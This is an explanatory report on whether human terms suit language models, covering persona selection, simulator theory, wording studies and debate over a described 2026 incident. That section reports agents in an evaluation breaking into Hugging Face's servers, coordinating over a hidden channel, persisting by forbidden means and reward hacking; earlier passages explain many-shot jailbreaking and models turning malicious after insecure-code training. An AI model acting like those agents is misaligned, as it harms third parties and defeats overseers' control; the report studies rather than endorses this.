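A chatbot's context usually begins with a system prompt, which contains instructions from whoever deploys the chatbot. A small experiment in 2026 tested what happens when the system prompt describes the user wrongly. In one scenario, the prompt asked for a friendly helper for young children, but the user, played by another language model, talked like an adult with financial worries. The aim was to see whether the chatbot would adjust to indirect evidence, so the user was not supposed to say "I am an adult".

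DeepSeek v4 Pro's written reasoning described the conversation as being about complex adult matters, but included a plan to explain them "in kid terms". In another scenario, the prompt described the user as an expert cardiologist, and the same model departed from its instructions when the user's messages didn't fit that description. Llama 3.3 mostly followed the prompt. When the prompt described the user as a novice cook, it did so even when the user explicitly asked for something else.

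Only seven scenarios were completed with DeepSeek, and the simulated users often made direct requests, which tested whether the model followed instructions rather than whether it adjusted to the user. The model's written reasoning may also not reflect how it reached its answer. Still, the first scenario suggests that a model can describe its user accurately without changing how it addresses that user.

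A reply in childish language fits the instructions but not the user. Since the system prompt is also part of the context, whether this counts as a failure to adapt depends on which of the two the reply should fit.

### Simulators and role play

This report has so far described the model as the thing that adjusts, but a model can write many characters. If a novelist's hero becomes more polite halfway through a book, the hero has changed and the novelist may not have. Several writers think we should describe chatbots the same way.

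The pseudonymous writer janus made this argument in the essay *Simulators* (2022), which was mainly about models that had only been pre-trained. In the essay, the model is a simulator, and the characters and situations it produces are simulacra. The model determines what a character does roughly as the laws of physics determine how an apple falls, and those laws don't change when the apple lands. On this view, a conversation changes the simulated character but not the simulator, meaning the trained weights.

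One result from Blevins and colleagues fits this view. When a model took over a speaker's part, its first reply generally resembled that speaker's earlier turns more than the other speaker's, as the original human replies did. So the model was continuing the part it had been given, not only copying the latest message.

Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds applied a similar idea to chatbots in *Role play with large language models* (2023). They describe a chatbot as playing a character, but warn that the comparison with a human actor can mislead, because the model may not have settled on one character. Their example is the game of twenty questions. A person who says "I've thought of an object" has normally chosen one, but a chatbot that says so may not have. If it reveals a pencil at the end and the user regenerates the answer, it may reveal a spoon instead, as long as a spoon also fits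 its earlier answers. Shanahan and colleagues therefore think of the model as maintaining a range of possible characters, which narrows as the conversation goes on.

In this account, a conversation narrows down which character the model is playing. If the office manager's chatbot replies in a chatty tone, stiffer characters become less likely, so its later replies will tend to be chatty too. This is close to the Bayesian account of in-context learning, with characters in place of concepts.

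### Persona selection

In post-training, developers train a chatbot to behave like one particular kind of character. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model*, a post from the AI company Anthropic, that pre-training teaches a model to simulate many characters, or personas, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, which they call the Assistant. They say the general idea isn't new and name janus and Shanahan among those who discussed it earlier.

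*The Persona Selection Model* describes this in terms of probability. After pre-training, a model has a wide distribution over possible personas for the Assistant, such as helpful, rude or manipulative ones. Each later training example is evidence that raises the probability of the personas that would have given the response it contains. The paper emphasises that this training still leaves a distribution, not a single persona, so the context can shift it again.

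Suppose that after post-training, the odds are one to a million that the Assistant agrees to every request, however harmful. A user then fills the context with invented exchanges in which the Assistant agrees, each twice as likely if the Assistant always agrees as if it doesn't. Twenty exchanges multiply the odds by 2²⁰, or about a million, which makes them roughly even. After 30, they are about a thousand to one in favour. These numbers are illustrative, but Marks and colleagues explain a real attack, many-shot jailbreaking, in this way.

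Some of their best evidence comes from training that had unexpectedly broad effects. When researchers trained models to write insecure code in answer to ordinary requests, the models also began to express a desire to harm people. This didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly asked for insecure code. The code was essentially the same, but a helpful assistant might write insecure code on request, while adding it unasked suggests malice. The difference would be hard to explain if training only strengthened particular outputs.

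Researchers have also found evidence inside models. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* describes patterns of activations that control character traits, including flattery and making things up. According to Marks and colleagues, training data, system prompts and examples in the context can shift these patterns. Other researchers identified an "Assistant Axis", a direction in the activations that separates the usual Assistant from other characters. Some conversations, such as emotional ones, can move a model along this axis, away from its usual behaviour. A similar direction exists before post-training.

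Together, these findings suggest that the model's activations adjust to the user during a conversation. Its weights don't change. "The character changed" describes the same event at a higher level, just as "the hero became polite" describes a change in the words on the page. Both descriptions can be true, and the one about character is useful if it helps predict new replies.

| Process | Weights | Activations | Character |
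|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training | Change | Respond differently to the same text afterwards | Developers make one kind of Assistant the default |
| A conversation | Stay the same | Change with each new token | The context favours some versions of the Assistant over others |
| A new conversation without notes | Stay the same | Start afresh | Returns to the default |

The persona account is hard to refute. Chatbots sometimes make mistakes that people rarely make, such as claiming that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is simulating a competent Assistant but lacks the ability to do it well, just as an author who is bad at mathematics can't write a convincing mathematician. That may be right, but it lets the account attribute human-like behaviour to the persona and everything else to poor execution. The account is easier to test when it predicts how training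 will generalise, because those predictions can fail.

### Is the Assistant only a role?

Someone could accept all of this and still object to the phrase "role play". An actor who plays Hamlet has a life outside the theatre, but a post-trained model has no comparable life. Its developers have built the Assistant's manner and preferences into the weights, and these traits appear in millions of conversations without anyone asking for them. If a person behaved kindly in every situation for years, we would say they were kind, not that they were playing a kind person. On this view, post-training produces a stable character, and a conversation changes only how that character expresses itself, much as a doctor talks differently to a child but remains the same person.

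The convergence studies give this objection some support. Instruction-tuned models usually matched their partner's style less than pre-trained models did, partly because they had habits of their own. The largest instruction-tuned Gemma model, for example, used conjunctions more often than people did. A system that could take on any role equally well should not have such habits. But Blevins and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for at least some of the difference, which is that instruction tuning encourages models to introduce new information.

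Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the start of a user's message in which the user would flip a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a simple probability problem, which the model tends to prefer, and tails meant writing a program to help poison a city's water. The text stopped just before the result. Claude continued it with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect appeared across many variations. Before post-training, the model gave each result a probability of about 50%.

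The model was writing the user's words here, so the Assistant's preferences had affected text that was not the Assistant's. This shouldn't happen if the model plays the Assistant only in the Assistant's turns. One explanation is that post-training gave the network itself something like preferences. Another is that it trained the network to predict conversations that go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues don't think the existing evidence settles such questions.

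There are several possible accounts of what lies behind the Assistant character that users talk to. At one extreme, the model is a "shoggoth", an alien creature that wears the Assistant as a mask and has goals of its own. At the other, it is like an operating system that runs the Assistant and has no goals. In between, a simple mechanism might select among personas, for instance by switching to whichever one keeps the user talking. The system could then adapt to a user, becoming steadily better at holding their attention, even though no character it portrayed was trying to.

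Context can easily displace a model's character, which suggests that the character is not fully stable. Many-shot jailbreaking can make a model agree to requests it would normally refuse. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without the usual chat formatting, it treated the sentence as part of a computer file and continued the file instead of writing a poem. *LLMs roleplay characters* also claims that developers other than Anthropic have made almost no effort to give the Assistant a coherent personality. If so, the stability of the Assistant's character may vary a great deal between companies.

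A model's character can be real even if it changes with context, since people change with their surroundings too. Researchers could measure how much contrary context it takes to shift each trait. They could also check whether traits that hold in ordinary chats still hold when the model writes code, works for hours as an agent or produces text outside the chat format. Some traits might be more stable than others, so that a model refuses to help poison anyone in almost any context but loses its chatty tone after two formal messages.

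## When do human terms for models mislead, and when does avoiding them?

People developed words such as "chatty" and "kind" to describe one another. If a language model is only a statistical approximator, we risk crediting it with too much when we use these words. But if it can adapt, the risk seems to be crediting it with too little by refusing to use any of them.

Neither conclusion strictly follows. Bacteria adapt to their surroundings, and the simulated chemical mixtures matched unfamiliar items, but they aren't like people. A system that closely approximates human writing will often behave as people do in that writing, for instance by apologising when someone complains. If a model only fits the probabilities of human text, that is a reason to expect humanlike behaviour from it, though not human feelings.

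Freire and colleagues describe a related distinction that psychologists make when studying how people attribute minds. They separate agency, which includes planning, self-control and communication, from experience, which includes pain, pleasure and hunger. The enactivists use "agency" more strictly. A human term can be right about a system's agency and wrong about its experience, or the reverse. A chess program that "wants" to protect its queen will probably move the queen out of danger, but it won't be upset if the queen is captured.

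### Seeing a mind in the words

People attribute minds on very little evidence. In a classic experiment described by Freire and colleagues, Heider and Simmel showed people an animation of moving triangles and circles, and viewers saw a story of pursuit, fear and escape. One evolutionary explanation is that mistaking a windblown bush for a predator is much less dangerous than failing to recognize a real one.

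Language triggers the same habit. Users of ELIZA, a simple chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy. Freire and colleagues call this impression "linguistic pareidolia", after the tendency to see faces in clouds, and warn that people may form it even when they know they are talking to a program.

The philosophers Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever argue that ELIZA quickly stops seeming to mean what it says, while a current language model can sustain that impression. Freire and colleagues reply that better performance could simply make the illusion stronger. That seems right, so the strength of the impression is weak evidence about the model. But their point doesn't show that the impression is always wrong, since people who are quick to see predators are sometimes right.

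### Wishful mnemonics

In 1976, the computer scientist Drew McDermott complained about the names AI researchers gave to parts of their programs. *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (Bender and Inie, 2026) quotes his example of a researcher who calls a program's main loop UNDERSTAND. The name is a wishful mnemonic. It reminds programmers what the loop is meant to do, but it also assumes that the loop does it, which the researcher still has to show. McDermott suggested calling the loop G0034 and then seeing whether anyone could be convinced that it implemented some part of understanding.

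The exercise also works on newer names. If SEAL's method had been called G0034 instead of "self-adapting", its test results would have been the same, but nobody would have got the idea that the model decides when to adapt. The researchers' program controls that. Other names describe what the experiments found. If Gibson and colleagues renamed their counting circuit G0034, a reader who followed the experiments would soon want to call it a counting circuit again.

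McDermott's rule puts the burden of proof on whoever chooses the name, and good evidence can meet it. Bender and Inie are stricter. They object to "reasoning", "skills" and even "ignore", since only something that can pay attention can ignore anything. They also say that flawless performance on a task people associate with intelligence doesn't make a system intelligent. If no performance could justify the word, their objection is partly about what "intelligent" means, so better test results won't settle it.

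### Who is responsible?

Bender and Inie also argue that human terms hide the people responsible for a system. "The model creates realistic video" leaves out whoever is using the model and why. "AI systems need more and more power every year" leaves out the companies that choose to build and run them.

"The car hit the cyclist" leaves out the driver in the same way. A machine can be the subject of a sentence without misleading anyone, as in "the washing machine flooded the kitchen." Such a sentence misleads when it leaves out a person's decision that matters. Removing the mental words doesn't fix this, because "the system produced an incorrect output" leaves out the developer just as "the model made a mistake" does.

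Ordinary words can hide responsibility too. Olson (2026), in *Don't be seduced by the language of AI*, objects to calling commercial AI companies "labs" because the word makes them sound like neutral research institutions.

Bender and Inie's other main concern is misplaced trust. Saying that a chatbot "told" someone something suggests that it meant to inform them. Companies strengthen this impression by giving their products a chat interface and having them write "I". Bender and Inie think the risk is greatest for vulnerable people, and they cite a link between frequent romantic exchanges with chatbots and higher levels of depression. That link doesn't establish which causes which, and it concerns how people use chatbots, which probably affects them much more than how newspapers describe chatbots.

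### The Grok apology

A case from January 2026 shows how human terms can affect reporting. *Anthropomorphism Is Breaking Our Ability to Judge AI* (Ball, 2026) describes how people had been using Grok, a model from Elon Musk's xAI, to generate sexualised images of women and underage girls. Several major outlets then reported that Grok had apologised, or that xAI was fixing its safeguards.

xAI had announced nothing of the kind. When Reuters asked for a comment, the company's press office sent its stock reply, "legacy media lies". The apology came from Grok's account on X, where a user had asked the model to write a "heartfelt apology". Grok produced a letter that expressed regret and said xAI was reviewing the matter. Reuters included it in a story that other outlets adapted, and later amended its own version.

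Ball points out that the letter contained no news, because Grok could not investigate what had gone wrong. A company's apology usually commits it to something, and reporters can check later whether it did what it promised. In this case nobody had committed to anything, though readers had reason to think the company was acting.

It is less clear that the reporters believed Grok was sorry. They may have thought xAI was speaking through Grok's account, which would be a mistake about who made the statement, not about a machine's mind. A headline like "Grok apologises" fits either mistake. The case is therefore good evidence for Bender and Inie's argument about responsibility, but weaker evidence that human terms make people believe machines have feelings.

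### Too little anthropomorphism

Some people think avoiding human terms is now more dangerous than using them. *How AI's humans talk about human-like AI* (Hurley, 2026) collects several of their statements. Henry Shevlin, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, warns of "insufficient anthropomorphism". He argues that people who think of these systems only as tools will imagine them as more passive and less intelligent than they are. A researcher at OpenAI who posts as "roon" concedes that human terms bring some bad abstractions, but thinks picturing "guys living in computers" prepares people for the future better than the alternative.

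The software engineer Sean Goedecke (2026) argues in *Why we should anthropomorphize AI agents* that we can predict the behaviour of agent systems better by treating them as humanlike than by treating them as stochastic parrots. He doesn't think this requires any claim about their inner lives. People say that Amazon "wants" or "is afraid of" something, and this helps them predict what the company will do even if no employee has that feeling. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called this way of predicting a system the intentional stance.

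It is fair to judge each picture of a model by how well it predicts the model's behavior, but neither always predicts better. GPT-4 nearly always failed at a cipher that shifts letters by two places. Anyone who pictured it as a person would have expected it to succeed, since a person who can shift letters by one place and by three can also shift them by two. McCoy and colleagues predicted this kind of failure by asking how often each task appears in internet text.

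Thinking of models as humanlike works better for those that learned to write insecure code and then began to express a desire to harm people, because a person who secretly sabotages a customer's software may well be malicious in other ways.

### Judging models by human standards

People can also underestimate a model by expecting it to work like a person. *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition* (Raphaël Millière and Charles Rathkopf, 2024) describes two versions of this mistake.

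One mistake is to assume that a model that fails a test lacks the ability being tested, when something else may have caused the failure. If a child gets an addition problem wrong because she couldn't read the question, nobody concludes that she can't add. Similarly, GPT-6 Astra scored far higher on ARC-AGI-3 when the harness kept the model's reasoning between moves.

The other mistake is to dismiss a successful method because people don't use it. A model might reliably solve a type of problem, including new cases, by a procedure that no person would follow. That is a reason to test the procedure on more cases, since it may fail where a person wouldn't. But if it keeps working, the difference from human methods doesn't make the ability fake.

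People can make these mistakes while using human terms freely. Someone who gives a model a school exam and reports that it "doesn't understand algebra" may be underestimating the model, even though "understand" is a human term and the exam is a human test. Avoiding human terms is therefore a separate policy from avoiding human standards.

*Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research* (Ibrahim and Cheng, 2026) identifies five assumptions that researchers carry over from people to models.

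| Area of research | Assumption | Where it has helped | An alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | Humanlike methods work best for models | Having models reason step by step in words | Letting models reason in their activations, without words |
| Alignment | A safe and helpful model must reason about human values | Training on people's ratings of answers | Specifying good behaviour without moral language |
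| Evaluation | Humanlike tests measure what models can do | Giving models standardised exams | Designing tests around the weaknesses of models |
| Explaining behaviour | Humanlike behaviour calls for humanlike judgements or intentions | Studying flattery and deception | Treating outputs as simulations that may not reflect the model's internal state |
| Use | Talking to a model is like talking to a person | Chat interfaces | Interfaces that show more accurately what a system can do |

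Ibrahim and Cheng think the field relies too much on humanlike approaches and so neglects other possibilities. They agree that these approaches have been productive and don't want researchers to abandon them. But some users, for example, like chatbots because a chatbot, unlike a person, won't judge them. A developer trying to imitate a human adviser could miss this advantage.

Their examples aren't equally convincing. They count the usual way of splitting text into tokens as humanlike because it produces meaningful units, but the pieces common tokenizers produce often mean nothing by themselves. Their alternative to reasoning in words, having a model reason entirely in its activations, might improve performance but would make the model's work harder for people to check.

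### How common are human terms?

Ibrahim and Cheng also measured how often human terms appear in research. They used a program that hides the name of a system in a sentence and asks a small language model which pronoun fits the gap. The score is the logarithm of a ratio:

score = log [P("he" or "she") / P("it")]

Suppose a sentence reads "The model struggles to follow the joke", and the program hides "the model". If the pronouns "he" and "she" together get a probability of 0.3 and "it" gets 0.2, the score is the log of their ratio, log 1.5, or about 0.41. A sentence counts as anthropomorphic if its score is above zero, and an abstract counts if it has at least one such sentence.

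Among 41,836 abstracts on language technology, the share with an anthropomorphic sentence rose from 5% in 2007 to 11% in 2022. Research on ethics, on dialogue systems and on how models work internally had the highest rates. For computer science papers from 2023 and 2024, Ibrahim and Cheng report a rise from 34% to 40%, and from just over 40% to 48% for papers about language models. These levels are doubtful because the axis on their graph of the same data ends at 30%, but the text and the graph both show an increase.

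The method measures how human a sentence makes a model sound, not whether the description is wrong. A paper that tests whether a model can plan, and finds that it can, might score as high as one that assumes this without testing.

News writers seem to be more restrained. SciTechDaily's *Does AI Really “Know” Anything?* (2026) describes a study by Jo Mackiewicz, Jeanine Aune and two colleagues, who searched more than 20 billion words of English-language news from 20 countries for mental verbs, such as "knows" and "learns", paired with "AI" or "ChatGPT". To their surprise, such pairs were infrequent.

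This doesn't contradict Ibrahim and Cheng, because the two studies counted different things. A search for mental verbs would miss "Grok apologises", which describes an act of communication. Counting verbs also doesn't measure the influence of each use, and one prominent headline about an apology may influence more people than many routine sentences.

### Does the wording change what readers think?

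Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested this by making two versions of published articles about language models and about recommendation systems, such as those that suggest films. One version said that nobody fully understands how language models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other said that nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them". They tried to keep the rest of the content the same.

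Participants in the United States answered questions about AI before and after reading seven or eight pages of one version. The researchers excluded people who failed a reading test, leaving 815 participants. The questions covered whom to hold responsible when AI causes harm, whether people might lose control of it, whether it will replace human workers, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society overall. Participants also described a conversation between a person and a chatbot, so the researchers could see whether participants had picked up the wording they had read.

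The wording made no substantial difference to people's views. The researchers used Bayes factors, which compare how well "no effect" and "some effect" each predict the data. They report evidence that the wording had little or no immediate effect, which is a stronger result than failing to detect an effect.

A fifth group of 97 people read articles warning of catastrophic risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change anyone's mind. Their views shifted substantially, and they also used more human terms in their own descriptions of the chatbot. Those articles made different claims from the others, so this result shows only that the questions could detect a change.

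The finding on responsibility is the most relevant to Bender and Inie. In one question, a restaurant's chatbot gives a customer the wrong opening hours, and participants rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI system by responsibility. If human terms shift blame from companies to machines, the shift should appear in these rankings. Hou and colleagues also mention two earlier studies, one led by Inie, that found no overall effect of such wording on judgements of AI products.

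These results count against the idea that a few human verbs in an article quickly mislead readers, but they don't show whether years of such wording have an effect. The participants had presumably read about AI that "thinks" many times before, and a few pages of more neutral prose may not undo that. The experiment also didn't measure how the wording affects people who write the news. In the Grok case, the main damage came before any reader saw the story, when reporters stopped looking for an answer from the company.

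### The quarrel over the Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents working on an evaluation coordinated and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. People who argued over how to describe this took most of the positions above.

The debate over these terms began before the best-known account appeared. On 28 August, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, responded to a post in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, had described agents as altruistic and self-sacrificing. Hurley reports that Kasirzadeh urged people in AI safety to stay scientifically and philosophically rigorous, and so to avoid loaded terms such as "self-sacrificing" and "suicide" when describing the shutdown of an agent.

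Her concern is reasonable, because "suicide" implies a life and perhaps despair. But "shutdown" leaves out details that people investigating the incident would want to know. Yudkowsky claimed that agents had caused their own shutdowns for the benefit of the group, after others had talked them into it. If that is accurate, a neutral description would need more than one word to include it.

The next day, Dwarkesh Patel, the podcaster who had interviewed Karpathy, published an account in what he called plain English. He described three successive "civilizations" of agents and compared two of the agents to Philip of Macedon and Alexander the Great. He drew on two long reports, one by OpenAI and one by the research groups METR and Redwood Research. Olson notes that neither report uses the word "civilizations".

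The neuroscientist Anil Seth called the account "dangerously misleading". Marcus (2026) reprints most of his objection in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*. Seth says that such language distracts from the poor security that allowed the attack, makes it harder to understand why the agents acted as they did, and encourages calls for AI rights on the grounds that agents might die or suffer.

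### Does talk of motives excuse the company?

Several critics shared Seth's worry about distraction. *Podcaster's Viral Post About the Hugging Face Hack Sparks Debate* (Wright, 2026) quotes the economist Christian Catalini, who denied that the model wanted to escape and told readers to look at the race between AI companies, which he said rewards them for neglecting security. Olson says OpenAI had noticed warning signs months earlier and failed to act.

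But attributing motives to a model doesn't have to excuse anyone. If a farmer knows that his dog wants to chase sheep and leaves the gate open, his knowledge makes him more responsible for what happens. Similarly, a company that knows its agents will keep trying by forbidden means has a stronger duty to contain them. Shevlin warned about insufficient anthropomorphism in reply to someone who had made the argument about blame, and the warning applies here because a company that thinks of its agents as passive tools may not see why it needs to contain them.

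Patel's story still had a drawback because readers following the fortunes of Alexander the Great are less likely to ask who set up the evaluation. The choice of events matters as much as the verbs, since a story with no mental verbs could just as easily leave out OpenAI's decisions.

### What the human words added

Seth objects to nearly all of Patel's mental language, from "giddy with excitement" to "figure out", but some of these terms imply much more than others.

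| Wording in Patel's account | What happened, as far as others could observe | What the word adds |
|---|---|---|
| Agents were "giddy with excitement" | They sent excited-sounding messages, some in capital letters | A feeling |
| Agents "died" | Their runs ended | The loss of a life |
| Agents sacrificed themselves | Some acted in ways that ended their own runs and were meant to help others | That they gave up something they valued |
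| Agents formed a "civilization" | More than a thousand shared a hidden channel and organised a hierarchy | A culture, and perhaps a claim to moral concern |
| Agents had to "figure out" what to do | They tried to solve a problem whose solution they didn't have | Very little, unless figuring something out requires consciousness |

Seth's argument is strong when applied to the words at the top of the table. For example, Patel wrote that an unsuccessful stretch of work probably felt like a week to an agent, but nothing in a log of messages shows that the agent felt anything.

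Seth's case against "figure out" is much weaker. GPT-6 Astra worked out the goals of unfamiliar games, whether or not it experienced anything. Seth says that agents follow their code as water finds its way down a slope, but nobody wrote code instructing the agents to set up a hidden message board. Concluding from such a low-level description that the agents can't figure anything out is the redescription fallacy.

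In a reply added to his essay and quoted by Wright, Patel says he would readily call a group of aliens a civilization if they behaved this way. He sees no value in refusing to speak of "intention, motivation, and collaboration" when the behaviour makes no sense without them. This is a good defence of "wanted to find out" and "worked together", but not of "giddy" or "died", which aren't needed to make sense of the behaviour.

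Wright takes a middle position. He used "groupthink" and "altruism" in his own coverage of the attack, and he thinks such words help tell a story as long as nobody takes them to imply consciousness. Hurley shows that opinion didn't divide by employer. Kasirzadeh and Shevlin both work at Google DeepMind. At OpenAI, chief executive Sam Altman insists that the technology is a tool, while roon wants people to picture someone inside the computer.

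### Aliens and storybooks

The comparison with aliens is weak in one respect, because language models have trained on countless stories in which characters sacrifice themselves for the collective. Aliens would never have read a human story, so if they talked of such sacrifice, we would have good reason to think they had developed the idea themselves. Olson quotes an agent whose written reasoning included "Emotional check… gut says… sacrifice", and argues that this isn't evidence of emotion. A model could produce those words because they suit the scene.

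In *AI agents are self-enacting storybooks of human culture*, Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi base their account on this point. They draw on Albert Lord's studies of singers in Yugoslavia who could perform epics for hours. The singers recombined stock heroes, battles and phrases rather than reciting memorised lines, so each performance was different. Farrell and Shalizi think a language model does something similar with human writing in general, including mathematics and programming. An agent system can also act out the story it is telling.

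This account explains why human terms fit the agents so well without assuming the agents have human feelings. The agents are just as dangerous under this account, because the Hugging Face servers involved were real. Human terms can also help with prediction, since someone who wants to know what an agent system might do next could ask what usually happens in stories of this kind.

The Mint column *Thinking of AI agents as digital humans is convenient* praises Patel's essay as an explanation but warns that readers who imagine human motives will miss the real ones. In its view, the agents were only using their token budgets to pursue their assigned goal, without loyalty or ambition. The column suggests that people had pictured something with a conscience, so they were surprised when the agents didn't hesitate to commit a crime.

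Yet "pursuing a goal" is also a human term, and so is "extreme persistence", a phrase Olson takes from OpenAI's explanation. OpenAI also blamed reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score in a way its developers didn't intend. The disagreement is about which goal explains the behaviour. Goedecke supports the humanlike view by pointing to agents that did work of no immediate benefit to themselves, but he also lists agents that argued or refused to cooperate. People do all of these things, so the humanlike view would have fitted almost any outcome.

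Researchers could separate the explanations better by giving a group of agents an isolated task in which helping another agent uses tokens and never improves anyone's score. If the agents still helped, a simple pursuit of the score would be a poor explanation. They could then remove all talk of a collective from the agents' messages. If the helping stopped, the agents had probably been following the story in those messages, and "loyal" would be a bad guide to what they would do in a different story.

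## Which words suit describing and comparing language models?

Anyone who reads that an agent was "loyal" will expect it to be loyal in other situations too. So one way to judge a vocabulary is to check whether the system would do what the words lead readers to expect.

Suppose an office manager asks an agent system for her company's total sales. The system writes a short program to add up a column of her spreadsheet, but the program stops with an error because some of the amounts are text, such as "£1,200". The system then writes a second program that removes the pound signs and commas before adding, and this one works. A colleague who reads the log says "the model learned from its mistake and changed its approach".

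The colleague's sentence sounds accurate, but it could lead someone to expect the system to get next month's spreadsheet right on the first try. The system is no more likely to do so than before, because its weights haven't changed, the error message will be gone from its context, and it saved no note.

### Words that depend on the system

In 2022, Shanahan wrote that a bare language model doesn't "really" know anything, because all it does is predict sequences. In 2024, he rejected some readers' interpretation that chatbots are just next-token predictors and can't have beliefs. He explained that when he says models don't literally have beliefs, he means that the word "belief" doesn't always suit what a model says, even where it would suit a person who said the same thing. He also regrets writing that many tasks can be "reduced to" next-token prediction. He would now write "cast as", because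 the earlier wording seemed to rule out calling a model intelligent.

He proposes that the right word depends on what the system can do. He thinks "belief" originally applies to situations like one where someone wants to know whether a pot is full, goes to look, and then speaks or acts differently. A bare model encodes knowledge, as an encyclopedia does, but is completely passive. A chatbot can hold a conversation but can't go and look at the pot. "Belief" needs fewer caveats as developers add images to the input, then tools for fetching web pages and running code, and then a body, either a robot or a figure in a simulated world.

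A simple chatbot can never look into a pot. A person on the telephone can't see the pot either, but they have looked into other pots and could come round to check this one.

The agent system with the spreadsheet does fairly well by this standard, because it tried something, found that it had failed, and did something else. Shanahan's scene is close to context sensitivity, but it also requires the system to get some of the context itself. His ordering doesn't measure how well a system does this. A robot that misreads most of what its camera records has more contact with the world than a text-only chatbot, but its report on the pot would be useless.

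### Replacing the human words

In *How to talk about "AI" without adding to the anthropomorphization*, Bender and Inie (2026) recommend describing software by what it is for, treating its users as the ones who act, and avoiding metaphors of thinking. They suggest substitutes for many common terms.

| Usual wording | Substitute | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | Probabilistic automation | Software calculates, and people do the thinking |
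| Model mistakes | Model errors | The same |
| Goal | Success condition | The same |
| Hallucination | Undesirable output | Software perceives nothing, and it produces good and bad output in the same way |
| Chatbot | Conversation simulator | The usual word puts software on an equal footing with people |
| ChatGPT assisted students | The students used ChatGPT | People act, and software is their tool |
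| AI agent | Probabilistic, unverified software manipulator | The usual word hides the interests and goals of people |

They admit that some of these are clunky, but think the extra effort can be useful if it makes people stop and consider what the technology does.

Some of their substitutes are clear improvements. "Good for", which they prefer to "good at", draws attention to the person who needs something done. "Success condition" is more exact than "goal" when somebody has specified one. But nobody gave the agents in the Hugging Face incident a success condition that mentioned a hidden message board, and people describing the incident need some word for what the agents were trying to do. "Undesirable output" loses information, because a rude reply is undesirable too. "False output" would also avoid human terms and describe the problem better.

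Someone who calls a system a "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" assumes that nobody has checked it, and will have to change the name if somebody does. This is the reverse of the fault McDermott described, in which a programmer names a loop UNDERSTAND before anyone has shown that it understands.

Shardlow and Przybyła (2022), in *Deanthropomorphising NLP*, grade wording instead of replacing it. They read 100 abstracts from a 2022 conference on language technology. Of the 81 that dealt with language models, 32 used anthropomorphic terms. They then proposed three grades:

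| Grade | Meaning | Their example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-anthropomorphic | Describes correctly how the model works, with no suggestion of human abilities | "We trained the model on the train portion of the dataset" |
| Ambiguous | Correct, but a non-expert could infer human abilities | "The model learnt the data structure during training" |
| Explicit | Wrongly credits the model with human abilities | "We taught the model how to understand and predict new information" |

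Shardlow and Przybyła advise researchers to avoid explicit anthropomorphism, but they accept ambiguous wording if the writer explains it well enough to prevent misunderstanding. The colleague could therefore keep "learned" and add that by next month the system will have lost what it learned.

This advice is practical because it doesn't require new words, but the grades depend on judgement. Shardlow and Przybyła count "the model predicted the class labels" as ambiguous and "the model correctly identified the labels" as explicit. Identifying something doesn't obviously take more of a mind than predicting it, since barcode scanners identify products. They acknowledge that one of them applied the grades and that other people might reach different conclusions.

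### Words that fit both people and machines

Barandiaran and Almendros sort terms into three columns so that people can talk about machines and humans together without claiming they are the same.

| Machine | Either | Human |
|---|---|---|
| Operation | Task | Action |
| Automaton | Performer | Agent |
| Automatic | Performant | Autonomous |
| End state | Goal | Purpose |

An operation is a series of events leading to an end state that someone outside the machine defines. An action gets its purpose from the agent who carries it out. Adding up sales figures is an operation when software does it and an action when a bookkeeper does it, but the task is the same. Like "task", the words "writer", "painter" and "interlocutor" belong in the middle column. They call ChatGPT an interlocutor automaton, or a "library-that-talks".

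The middle column is useful for comparisons because two people can agree that a system completed a task as well as a bookkeeper would, even if they disagree about whether the system is an agent. The column includes the word "goal", which Bender and Inie would replace.

The outer columns are more controversial. They rest on the enactivist account of agency, which requires a system to have norms of its own, so a functionalist would not accept that every language model belongs on the left. "Automaton" may also make readers think of a music box that plays the same tune whatever happens. The agent system wrote a different program after receiving an error message, so it isn't automatic in that sense.

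### Mental words with a warning attached

Dennett's intentional stance allows ordinary mental words as a shorthand for predicting behaviour. Shanahan gives the example of saying that a watch "doesn't realise" the clocks have changed. This is harmless because nobody tries to correct a watch by talking to it. He thinks the stance is riskier with language models, partly because telling some models to "think step by step" improves their answers, which gives people a practical reason to talk to a model as if the shorthand were literally true.

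Some philosophers go further than Dennett's stance requires. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) describes interpretationism, the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if its behaviour is well explained by supposing that it has them and is rational. People pass this test, unlike apples, and the paper argues that language models sometimes do too, for instance when they use a new name to refer to something. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein look at a model's internal representations as well as its dispositions to act.

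In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers proposes terms that leave this dispute open. A system quasi-believes a claim if people can interpret its behaviour as showing belief in that claim, whether or not it really believes it. If the agent system removes pound signs from the amounts, it quasi-believes that the signs caused the error. Chalmers ascribes such states to something tied to the memory of one conversation, not to the weights. This suits the spreadsheet case because the quasi-belief will last only as long as the conversation.

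Critics of the term object that almost anything can have quasi-beliefs. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, quotes Chalmers's admission that they are "cheap", since a robot vacuum cleaner with a map quasi-believes that the flat has a certain shape. Congdon adds that a model's quasi-beliefs can reverse at once if a user asks it to play a villain, which makes them poor guides to what it will do elsewhere. Chalmers's reply to this kind of worry is that a core of consistent behaviour is enough. The reason a quasi-belief changed also matters. A system that ignored an error message would be worse, because the message is evidence about the spreadsheet. But a request to play a villain isn't evidence about anything, and a person who agreed to it would also say things they didn't believe.

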